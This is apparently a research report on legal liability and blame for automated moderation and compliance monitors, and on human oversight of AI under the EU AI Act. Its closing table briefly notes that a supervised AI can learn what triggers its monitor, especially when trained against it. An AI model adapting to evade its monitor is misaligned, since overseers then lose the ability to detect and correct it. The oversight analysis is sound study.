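If an automated detector allows a post that leads to someone's death, the platform will rarely be liable under US law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Congress passed it after a New York court ruled in 1995 that Prodigy, an online service that screened its message boards, was as liable for users' posts as a newspaper is for its articles. An earlier ruling had protected CompuServe, a rival that did not screen posts. Together, the rulings made it legally safest for services not to screen posts at all, and Congress meant Section 230 to remove that incentive. It protects platforms for what they leave up and, in a separate clause, for what they remove in good faith.

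Since a 1997 appeal ruling in favour of AOL, courts have mostly held that Section 230 protects platforms even when someone had told them about the post. A platform's knowledge therefore seldom affects its liability, although knowledge decides many cases against employers. Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes, copyright and some sex-trafficking claims. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove intimate images published without consent, within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's own recommendations.

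*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) suggests that many claims would fail even without Section 230. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting the attack. The companies allegedly knew that the group used their services and did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user, and failing to remove someone is not the same as knowingly helping with a particular attack. The decision interprets one anti-terrorism law, and the Court left room for cases in which a platform deliberately promotes such material. But the Court's reasoning closely fits a detector's mistakes of omission, because a platform whose detector misses a post has done little more than fail to stop it.

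The same rules give Americans whose accounts were wrongly closed few grounds to sue. A platform in the United States can therefore set its moderation thresholds almost anywhere without owing damages, either to users it wrongly removes or to people harmed by content it leaves up.

### Does looking create knowledge?

In the EU, a platform's liability for illegal material that users post depends on what the platform knows. Under Article 6 of the DSA, it is not liable as long as it has no actual knowledge of the material and, where someone claims damages, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act quickly to keep this protection. If moderation software misses illegal material and nobody has told the platform about it, the miss alone does not make the platform liable. A sufficiently clear notice from a user counts as knowledge, and Meta says that people,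 not software, handle all such notices.

A platform that searches for illegal content will find some, but under Article 7 it does not lose its protection solely because it searches voluntarily, in good faith and with diligence, and Article 8 bars authorities from imposing a general duty to monitor. However, Article 7 does not protect what the platform does with the search results. According to the DSA's preamble, a platform can gain actual knowledge through its own investigations, so one whose moderator recognises an illegal threat and leaves it up is in the same position as one that ignored a notice.

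It is less clear whether a score counts as knowledge when no person has seen the post, because the DSA doesn't specify this. One argument against is that classifiers look mostly for breaches of the platform's terms, so an alert for "hateful conduct" is not a finding that the post is illegal. An alert that is wrong one time in ten is also weak evidence about any single post. But a platform that trusts a score enough to delete posts automatically will struggle to argue that the same score gave it no knowledge of a post it left up. A cautious company can avoid the question by deleting everything that scores high, which protects the company but harms users. To discourage this, the DSA's preamble calls for reliable technology and safeguards against unjustified removals.

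US law similarly requires platforms to report any child abuse material they find, but not to search for it. Both systems are more lenient on platforms than US workplace safety law is on employers, who can be liable for breaches they should have discovered.

A platform can still be fined in Europe for a persistently bad detector. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. European users also have rights over false alarms that Americans lack. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on appeals, which a platform may not leave to software alone. If no person had any part in refusing Hanson's appeal from Portugal, Meta broke the law. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and contesting decisions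 fall short of the Digital Services Act.

Users can also turn to independent bodies, whose decisions do not bind the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, which its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes as a certified alternative to the courts, covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. According to Euronews (2026), it reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and disagreed with 70% of those decisions. The platforms' overall error rate is probably much lower, but users had already alerted them to these posts.

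### Meta looks for less

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, instead of scanning for every kind of violation. Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him as saying that the filters would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content". Meta also relaxed several of its rules, including those on hateful speech, and ended its US fact-checking programme.

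FIRE, a US free speech group, called the relaxed rules promising and thought narrower automated flagging would improve them. The digital rights group EFF also wanted fewer mistakes and the extra staff Meta promised for appeals, but condemned the rule changes for allowing more abuse of LGBTQ people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including bullying and incitement to violence.

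Meta's enforcement fell sharply in the first quarter of 2025. It acted on 3.4 million Facebook posts for hateful conduct, the fewest since 2018, and spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. In the EU, software still made about half of the removals for hateful conduct in the first six months of the year.

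Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) credits the changes with halving enforcement mistakes in the United States, while violations stayed about as rare as before in most areas. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, objects that a company that removes less will also remove less by mistake. The objection is mathematically sound, since going from 100 removals with 10 mistakes to 50 with 5 would halve Meta's mistakes without making it any more accurate. Precision would show whether Meta's judgement had improved, but Meta published no global figure for it until the third quarter of 2025, so the periods before and after the change can't be compared. Since then, precision has risen slightly on Facebook, from just over 90% to about 91%, and more on Instagram, from just over 87% to about 92%. Whatever the reason for the drop in wrongful removals, it benefits users whose posts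 the old filters would have removed.

There is some evidence that moderation missed more violating content. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta acknowledges that violent and graphic content on Facebook increased because of changes to reduce mistakes. Meta then tightened its guidance, and by the end of the year such content had fallen to about 0.15% of views. It was back above 0.20% by mid-2026, which Meta attributes to world events. The reported recall of 52% on Facebook is what we would expect from a higher threshold, but there is also no earlier figure to compare it with.

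The plan also moved work from the detector to users, who now have to notice and report lesser breaches. In the first half of 2025, people in the EU appealed 1.9 million times after Meta declined to remove a Facebook post they had reported, and Meta reversed its decision in about one case in ten. Meta had promised staff, but it laid off thousands of people in 2026, including some who handled appeals.

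## How observers divide blame between people and machines

When Instagram suspended the No Kings account, Meta eventually blamed an AI tool. The NTSB attributed the two Ford crashes mainly to the drivers. Anyone judging such a failure has to decide how much of the blame belongs to the machine and how much to the people around it. Two well-known accounts differ on how these judgements tend to go wrong. The first is that some failures leave nobody we can fairly blame, and the second is that somebody nearly always gets the blame, but often the wrong person.

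### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the control and knowledge conditions of moral responsibility. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge and control.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The manual tells operators what the machine will do, so they answer for it when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers for it when it doesn't.
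3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. For some of what such machines do, therefore, nobody meets the condition, and it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works, not a manufacturing flaw.

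Another example is closer to a compliance monitor. A system checks biopsy pictures for lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms, which can distress healthy patients and cost them money. Matthias thinks we can't justly blame the programmer for these false alarms if everyone knew the system's limits beforehand.

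This example fits the argument badly. Nobody could predict which healthy patient the system would flag, but its designers chose to accept more false alarms and could have measured how many there were. The safety manager on the scaffolder's site could likewise know that the camera would miss more people, but not which ones. Matthias concedes that the lift's manufacturer might similarly be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. A hard-hat detector that its vendor trains once and then leaves unchanged also only partly fits the third premise, though Matthias adds that nobody can inspect a neural network to see what it has failed to learn.

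The philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects the idea that technology creates gaps in responsibility in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* sets out his reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility for the harm to a person, there is no gap. If we can't, and machines are not fitting targets of blame, then nobody is to blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. Tigard also suggests that some kinds of responsibility might suit some machines, and the philosopher Christian List has compared certain AI systems to group agents.

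The second half of the dilemma leaves nearly all of Matthias's argument intact. He already accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, as when a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and that society then shares the cost. He worries that such cases will become common as people rely more on learning machines, and telling the injured that it is confused to look for a culprit doesn't prevent that.

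*Mele's Digital Zygote* argues against Tigard's view that existing practices, such as taking measures against designers, can deal with the problem. It questions how anyone could ensure that such measures correspond to the harm a neural network actually caused, when people can see so little of how it works. Repairing the network afterwards also doesn't stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

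*Find the Gap* disputes Matthias's first premise. It argues that people often act without full knowledge or control, and that if this were enough to remove responsibility, holding each other responsible would make no sense. It defends holding people responsible because doing so helps make them more responsible. For example, a vendor that has to answer for its detector's misses has a reason to look for them.

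That reply fits compliance monitors well, because when they fail, somebody often knew enough to act. Michigan's officials could have checked a sample of the fraud findings, and Uber's managers had recordings of their drivers. A true responsibility gap is more plausible where a deployer has tested the monitor, published its error rates and staffed the reviews, and the monitor still misses someone in a way nobody foresaw.

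### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, is less concerned about a missing culprit than about a convenient one. In premises, the argument is:

1. In a highly automated system, designers, managers, regulators, operators and software all have some control over the outcome.
2. The operators present when it fails often have little of that control, and may lack the information they need.
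3. Regulations, official reports and news coverage still concentrate on those operators.
4. The operators therefore take more blame than their control warrants, while the system keeps its good name.

The crumple zone of a car protects the person inside, but here the person is the part that crumples.

Elish's main aviation case is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, while the plane was over the Atlantic, ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. It hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

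The pilots had a stall warning, which is a kind of monitor. When the nose was at its highest and the stall at its worst, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

French investigators listed the crew's responses, the crew's training and the system's feedback among the causes. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN's report didn't mention until its second half that Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had started to replace them.

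Elish finds the same tendency in the rules. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 had not failed by its certification standards, so under these rules only the pilots could have failed.

Elish describes a similar pattern after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in one tank, so operators judged its level from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and the press blamed human error.

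Elish herself accepts that the Air France pilots should have had the knowledge and the time to recover, so some of the blame was fair. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, where plaintiffs and the press blamed the manufacturer and its computer. Those overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault, and the operators could not have seen that the machine had malfunctioned. If crumple zones form mainly in the days after a dramatic accident, they should be more likely after a fatal crash than after thousands of wrong fraud findings that come to light over years.

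Avery's more basic objection, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, is that Elish's evidence is anecdotal. A company's obvious motive to blame its operator doesn't explain why jurors or strangers would blame the operator too.

The two accounts call for different responses. If there is a gap, a search for the culprit will either fail or end with someone innocent, and society has to cover the harm another way, such as through insurance. If there is a crumple zone, the search stopped too early and should move on to whoever designed the warning or delayed the new sensors. Both can be true of the same accident, since an operator may get the blame because nobody else obviously deserves it. Experiments can test whom observers blame, which is much of what Elish claims, but they can't confirm or refute Matthias because they can't show whether anyone deserves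 blame.

### When a machine hands over to a person

Avery recruited US citizens eligible for jury service. In the main experiment, 30 of them read 16 reports of crashes in which a car's AI had told the driver to take over. The reports varied in how difficult the situation was, how out of practice the driver was, and whether the crash came soon after the handover or much later. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning equal fault.

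The average was 12.5, and no report averaged above 28, even those in which the driver had very little time. Two more groups of 30 judged the driver against the AI's developers (average 12.5) or against the company that built it (15.4). A further 35 people gave much the same answer whether asked about fault, cause, blame or legal liability. Avery calls this "fumble bias". The suggested explanation is that people see wrongdoers as the causes of harm but don't think a machine can do wrong.

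In another of Avery's experiments, 130 people read about a case close to a false alarm. Half read that an AI advised a judge on bail, and half read that a human expert did. The adviser rated a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault as "high risk" and recommended bail of $40,000, when $5,000 would arguably have been more usual. The judge followed the recommendation. The man couldn't pay and spent a significant time in jail before prosecutors dropped the case.

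Participants rated who was to blame on a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser). The average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a human expert. The second average is too close to 50 to show that participants blamed the judge more than the expert.

Participants had read that the judge was ultimately responsible and had to review every case, so assigning the judge more than half the fault isn't obviously biased. The nine-point difference is better evidence of bias, because the judge did exactly the same thing in both stories. But the scale measures how participants split fault between the judge and the AI, so the difference could mean that they blamed the AI less without blaming the judge any more.

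In a follow-up with 80 people, half also read about research on why people perform badly when they take over from machines. They averaged 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others. The text stated plainly that handovers set people up to fail, so some participants may have given the answer it suggested. Still, the result suggests that an expert witness could change how much observers blame the person.

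### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), a preprint of a paper published in 2020, Awad, Levine and colleagues had participants rate each party separately. Each car had a main driver and a backup who watched and could take over, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the backup did nothing. In others, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into a pedestrian.

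When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got the blame. In the first study, with 786 participants, making the mistake added about 63 points to a driver's rating. Being a person instead of a machine added about one point, which could easily be chance.

Participants blamed the machine less than the person when both made a mistake. The table shows ratings from the second study, in which 382 participants judged cars controlled jointly by a person and a machine. The ratings combine blame and causal responsibility, and the machine's ratings combine those for the car and its maker.

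| Who drove and who watched | Rating for the person | Rating for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Person drove, machine watched | about 73 | about 49 |
| Machine drove, person watched | about 70 | about 60 |

A fully autonomous car that made the same mistake with no backup got a rating of about 76. The machine's rating was therefore about 16 points lower when a person also failed, even though the machine's mistake was the same.

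This only partly supports Elish. Awad and colleagues attribute the difference to reduced blame for the machine, whereas Elish's crumple zone implies that the person takes on extra blame. Participants rated the person and the machine as equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain the difference. In a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, the difference in blame disappeared.

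People aren't always lenient towards machines. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, even in situations that might be harder for an automated vehicle. The most likely reason for the contrast is that they compared an automated car with a car driven by a person, whereas machines seem to receive less blame when a person is there to share it.

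### Where the blame goes when the AI can't take it

A court can't make software pay, so any fault that jurors want to assign to it has to go elsewhere. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where mock jurors put that fault. Their 199 US participants each judged two of four stories about accidental harm, such as an AI system deleting a business's data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and had them divide the fault again among the other three.

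In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. They did so in nearly 40% of judgements on the two stories in which the company deploying the AI had contributed to the harm, compared with 16% and 10% on the other two. So some participants may have shifted fault from the company to the AI.

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to describe fault that moves from the AI to the victim or the user instead of to the deployer. They illustrate it with three participants who gave identical answers about a leaked manuscript in the first round and then diverged.

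| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Participant B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Participant C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

Participant A moved the AI's whole 15% to the deployer. Participant B scaled up the other three shares in proportion, which gave the deployer only 7 of the 15 points. Participant C reduced the deployer's share and more than doubled the victim's. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced compensation by the victim's own share of fault, the victim could recover $90,000 under A's division, $88,000 under B's and $75,000 under C's.

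The leakage rate depends on whether A or B is the benchmark. Measured against A, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault (73%). Measured against B, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%).

The 73% figure depends on the assumption that a deployer should answer for its AI much as an employer answers for an employee. One participant reasoned, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." But someone who disagrees isn't necessarily making a mistake. The 27% figure is better evidence that blame drifted, because it is based on scaling up the remaining shares in proportion, which is how American law usually reallocates the share of a party who can't pay. Even that figure may be too high, because some participants may simply have had second thoughts, and no group repeated the task with the AI still on the list to check for this.

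Participants rarely adjusted their findings to help the victim get paid. In a third round, many of them learned of a legal rule under which a small change in someone's share of the blame could decide who paid. They made a change that affected who paid in only 10 of 258 such judgements. Most of those who explained such a change cited new arguments or assumptions about the facts and did not mention the money.

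### From machines that act to machines that watch

The machines in most of these experiments drive, recommend bail or delete files, whereas a compliance monitor only watches what other people do.

The closest comparison to a missed alert is the car in Awad and colleagues' study, with a person driving and a machine monitoring. If observers judged the scaffolder's injury similarly, they would blame him most, for taking off his hard hat, and blame the camera and its maker less but still substantially. But the machine in that study could take control of the car, while a camera can only send an alert, so observers may expect less of the camera.

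Neither the study nor the stories that Avery and Nguyen and colleagues used included anyone in the position of the supervisor, who neither broke the rule nor got an alert about it. They therefore don't show whether observers would excuse a supervisor because the camera sent no alert, or blame the supervisor for relying on it. It is easier to predict how observers would react if the supervisor ignored a correct alert. They would probably blame the people, because the monitor worked correctly and only the people made mistakes.

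The bail experiment, in which the judge is the reviewer, is the closest match to a false alert. Its result suggests that observers would blame a caseworker who approved a wrong fraud finding somewhat more than the software that proposed it. When a machine does harm entirely by itself, like the backup that swerved into a pedestrian, observers blame it as much as they would a person.

These results imply that a deployer could reduce the blame on its system, and perhaps on itself, by adding a reviewer who approves three hundred proposals a day, even if that reviewer never catches an error. This is an inference from stories about cars and a judge, but it would be easy to test with stories about cameras.

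The participants were also online volunteers who read a short story, whereas real jurors hear evidence for days and then have to persuade each other. The jury in *Benavides* put a third of the responsibility on Tesla, so people can still blame the machine when the driver is obviously at fault.

### Misplaced blame and shared blame

Several people can deserve blame for one accident, so an uneven split doesn't by itself show that blame is misplaced. Showing that requires an independent standard for how blame should be divided. One possible standard is that people should get less blame if they were less able to prevent the harm.

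In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) studied how 250 people assigned responsibility for a crash. Each participant read one of five versions of a crash in which a partially automated car suddenly told its driver to take over. In one version the driver was attentive. In the other four, the driver was distracted by the car's screen or by a wandering mind, for a shorter or longer time. Participants rated how able the driver was to handle the situation, then how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

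Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but this did not clearly reduce the blame they gave them. By the study's best estimate, participants gave a driver about 4 points less blame if they rated that driver 50 points less able on a 100-point scale. The results are consistent with a reduction of up to about 12 points, or with none. Participants did not shift blame to the car or its maker either.

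There is a good argument that this is not a mistake. Drivers who read the news on the car's screen reduced their own ability, as John did when he threw away the treadmill's instruction booklet. Daydreaming is a better test because people seldom choose to do it. Participants blamed daydreamers about as much as drivers who had used the screen. Some explained that drivers accept the job of supervising when they buy or use such a car. On this view, a driver's ability is really reduced, but that does not excuse the driver. The argument is weaker for a supervisor whose employer put up the cameras and cut the time for walking the yard, since the supervisor chose neither.

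A stricter standard applies when the state assigns blame, as in the prosecution of Uber's safety driver. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that official blame for failing to prevent a crash is legitimate only if we could expect the person to foresee the danger and prevent it. Researchers could measure this by putting other people in the same position. Placing most of the blame on the supervisor who overlooked the scaffolder is fair if most trained supervisors with the same cameras and workload would have noticed him, even though the camera failed too, but misplaced if most would also have overlooked him. Other drivers avoided the stopped vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, which is similar evidence against the two Ford drivers, but a fair comparison would need drivers who were also supervising hands-free automation.

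An experiment could test whether observers respond to such facts by describing the same missed hard hat to everyone and varying only the supervisor's position. In one version, the supervisor would have a clear view and time to look. In another, the safety manager would have cancelled the walks and secretly raised the threshold. Participants would rate the scaffolder, supervisor, manager, vendor and camera separately, so that they could blame one more without blaming another less. If the supervisor got as much blame in the second version as in the first, and the manager got little in either, that would be strong evidence of a moral crumple zone. A third group could read the second version with a neutral account of what supervisors in that position usually notice. If the account lowered the supervisor's blame, the original judgement would have rested partly on ignorance, which a court can correct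 with evidence.

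## What carries over to people supervising AI

Most people in the blame experiments judged somebody else's accident. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had people supervise an AI-controlled machine themselves, then asked how responsible they felt when it crashed. This reverses the arrangement on the scaffolder's site, where a machine checks a person. Laws and companies use the term "human oversight" when a person monitors an AI system and can intervene. In a partly automated car, the driver supervises the system while it also checks the driver.

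### One option or six

The 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out actions it rated unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

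In each of the first nine situations, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one failure.

Participants with one option made better and faster decisions in the first nine situations. This is unsurprising, because the only action they could select was the correct one. They refused it only 22 times in roughly 700 decisions. It is more surprising that participants with two options did not do significantly better than those with six, even though the AI had removed four unsuitable actions.

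After the crash, participants rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with one option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. People with two, four or six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening overseers' sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But nobody in the experiment could have prevented the last crash. Participants with six options felt more responsible than participants with one, even though they had no more control over it. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices". A company that did so might end up with reviewers who blame themselves for failures they could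 not have stopped, which would make them well suited to serve as a moral crumple zone.

The study is less clear about whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. In their abstract, Faas and colleagues report that ratings of the AI and its developer did not change between the groups. In their results section, they report the same for the developer, but a significant difference in ratings of the AI (p < .01), mainly between people with one option and people with six. The results section deserves more weight because it reports the test itself. However, Faas and colleagues write there only that the ratings "varied more" with one option, so we can't tell whether participants held the AI more or less responsible, or whether they displaced responsibility, as Thiel and colleagues suspected monitored employees did.

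The participants were online volunteers, and no real drone crashed. An overseer who feels less responsible may watch less carefully, but Faas and colleagues measured participants' feelings and did not test what effects those feelings had.

### Noticing an error, then correcting it

The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. It treats monitoring as signal detection, the kind of task Mackworth used in his clock test. The signals are cues that something is wrong, such as an output that conflicts with a reliable record. Overseers collect these cues until they have enough evidence to act, and then they need an effective way to act. The framework lists three conditions for successful monitoring and two for successful intervention. The examples of failure in the table come from cases and experiments described earlier,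 except for the caseworker, who is hypothetical.

| Condition | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Does the overseer have the right information? | Google's reviewer saw a father's photographs but not the nurse's request for them |
| The overseer detects it | Does the overseer notice the relevant cue? | A radiologist overlooks a rare cancer |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | Does the overseer understand what the cue means? | Michigan's agency treated an unanswered questionnaire as support for a fraud finding |
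| The overseer is able to act | Does the overseer have the authority, skill and willingness? | A caseworker has no permission to overrule the software |
| A suitable action exists | Would any available action help in time? | Every action in the last drone video led to a crash |

More training would help with some of these failures but not with the last two, where an overseer can notice everything and still be unable to prevent the harm.

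Not all overseers work in real time. In Gaube and colleagues' example of a hospital that uses AI to read brain scans, a radiologist corrects a single report, a developer looks for a decline in accuracy over many scans, and a compliance officer can demand that the developer retrain the system. Some faults, such as unfair treatment of one group of patients, may show only when someone compares many cases.

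Treating overseers as detectors also means that they have a false-alarm rate. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong decisions but also changes 5% of the right ones for the worse. The reviewer fixes 12 errors and adds 49, so the final number of errors is 57 instead of 20. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

base rate × detection rate > (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

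where the base rate is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong. This reviewer can spoil at most about 1.2% of the right decisions before doing more harm than good. If the AI improves until only 2 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, that limit falls to about 0.12%. A better AI system therefore needs a much more careful reviewer, or one who intervenes very rarely. The calculation counts all errors as equally bad, though, and a reviewer who prevents one fatal mistake may be worth a good many needless corrections.

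Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Using it on the hiring case, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. This suggests the template can help people find gaps in a plan, but Gaube and colleagues have not tested whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

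### Does a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty of these restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

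According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They accept wrong outputs and overrule right ones. Police in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. American judges reject algorithms' advice much more readily, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release. A rule that requires a reviewer therefore makes a faulty system look safer without making it much safer, so an agency can adopt software that it would otherwise have to improve or give up. The agency can also blame the reviewer when the software fails.

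In *State v. Loomis* (2016), one of Green's examples, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided the judges kept their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. Green objects that the score cannot improve sentencing if it must not change any sentence.

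In another case, Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief and the vendors blamed the investigators, and the chief disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors, who chose to put such a system into use, were more responsible than the officers.

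Green's claim about what reviewers can do is too general. In Queensland, people rejected about 96% of the cases that the traffic-camera software selected, and they seem to have caught most of its mistakes before anyone was fined. A reviewer can usually see in the picture whether a driver is holding a phone, but much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge cannot check by looking at a file.

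The best reply accepts the evidence but draws a different conclusion. As Faas and colleagues describe it, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) holds that effective oversight requires overseers to understand the situation and be able to affect the outcome, and that pseudo-choices should not satisfy the law. The EU's AI Act requires oversight to be effective, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who rubber-stamps outputs does not meet this standard. If regulators enforce the standard, it will count against the systems Green worries about instead of helping to justify them.

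The strength of this reply depends on enforcement. Green points out that none of the seven policies requiring "meaningful" involvement defines it, and that the usual aids to oversight have a poor record. Explanations, for example, can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues agree that it is hard to test whether oversight meets a legal standard. A regulator would need to know how many errors reviewers catch and how many they add, but a deployer that has never measured either can still claim to have oversight because it employs a reviewer.

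Green does not want to leave decisions to software alone, and accepts that better design could help. In some experiments, people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, agencies should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned oversight works, and get public approval.

### What the EU AI Act requires

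According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design AI systems classified as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Overseers don't have to watch the system all the time. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists what they must be able to do: understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

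Under Article 26, deployers must monitor how the system works, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a division of labour in which the provider designs the system so that people can oversee it and the deployer organises the oversight.

The duty to enable people to stay alert to automation bias is the hardest to fulfil, because the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the machine. The data-protection briefing TechDispatch (2025) says it is wrong to assume that human operators know what to do and are able to do it. A deployer could train its reviewers on automation bias, give them three hundred cases a day, and find that they still approve nearly everything.

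Many, but not all, workplace monitoring systems count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify systems as high-risk if they monitor or evaluate workers' behaviour, including whether workers follow workplace rules. The guidelines exclude systems that an employer uses purely for safety or only to meet an outside legal duty. They also exclude systems that support workers in their tasks without pressing them to produce more, if the systems alert only the worker. The table applies these distinctions to four monitoring systems.

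| Monitor | High-risk as a workplace monitor? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Van camera that produces a weekly score for each driver | Yes | It evaluates the driver's behaviour |
| Hard-hat camera that the employer uses only to prevent injuries | No | Its purpose is purely safety |
| Hard-hat camera that the employer also uses for discipline | Yes | Safety is no longer its only purpose |
| Drowsiness detector that warns only the driver | No | Nobody else gets the alert |

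The scaffolder's employer could thus buy a camera only for safety and later bring it under the Act's oversight rules by using its log to discipline someone. Until then, these rules would not require anyone to oversee the camera, even though the scaffolder could die if it missed something. The camera might already be high-risk, however, if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law covers, such as a machine.

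The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The duties are not in force yet. An amendment to the Act moved their start date for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports.

### Watching a worker and watching an AI system

Some lessons from monitored workers depend on the workers being human. Lessons that come from the limits of whoever is watching, or from the power of whoever owns the system, are more likely to apply to AI.

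| Point | Lesson from monitored workers | Does it hold for supervised AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The prospect of getting caught can reduce rule-breaking | Not in the ordinary sense |
| Adaptation | People learn what sets the monitor off | Yes, especially when the AI trains against the monitor |
| Blame | The person closest to a failure can take too much of it | Yes, and probably more so |
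| Defence | The accused needs a chance to answer an alert | Not for the AI, but yes for the people it affects |
| Control of the log | Whoever holds the log decides what others can prove | Yes |
| Volume | Rare errors are easy to miss | Yes, and probably more so |
| Speed | An alert helps only if someone can act in time | Yes, but software can wait for approval |
| Judging the work | A supervisor can check an alert at a glance | Only for some tasks |

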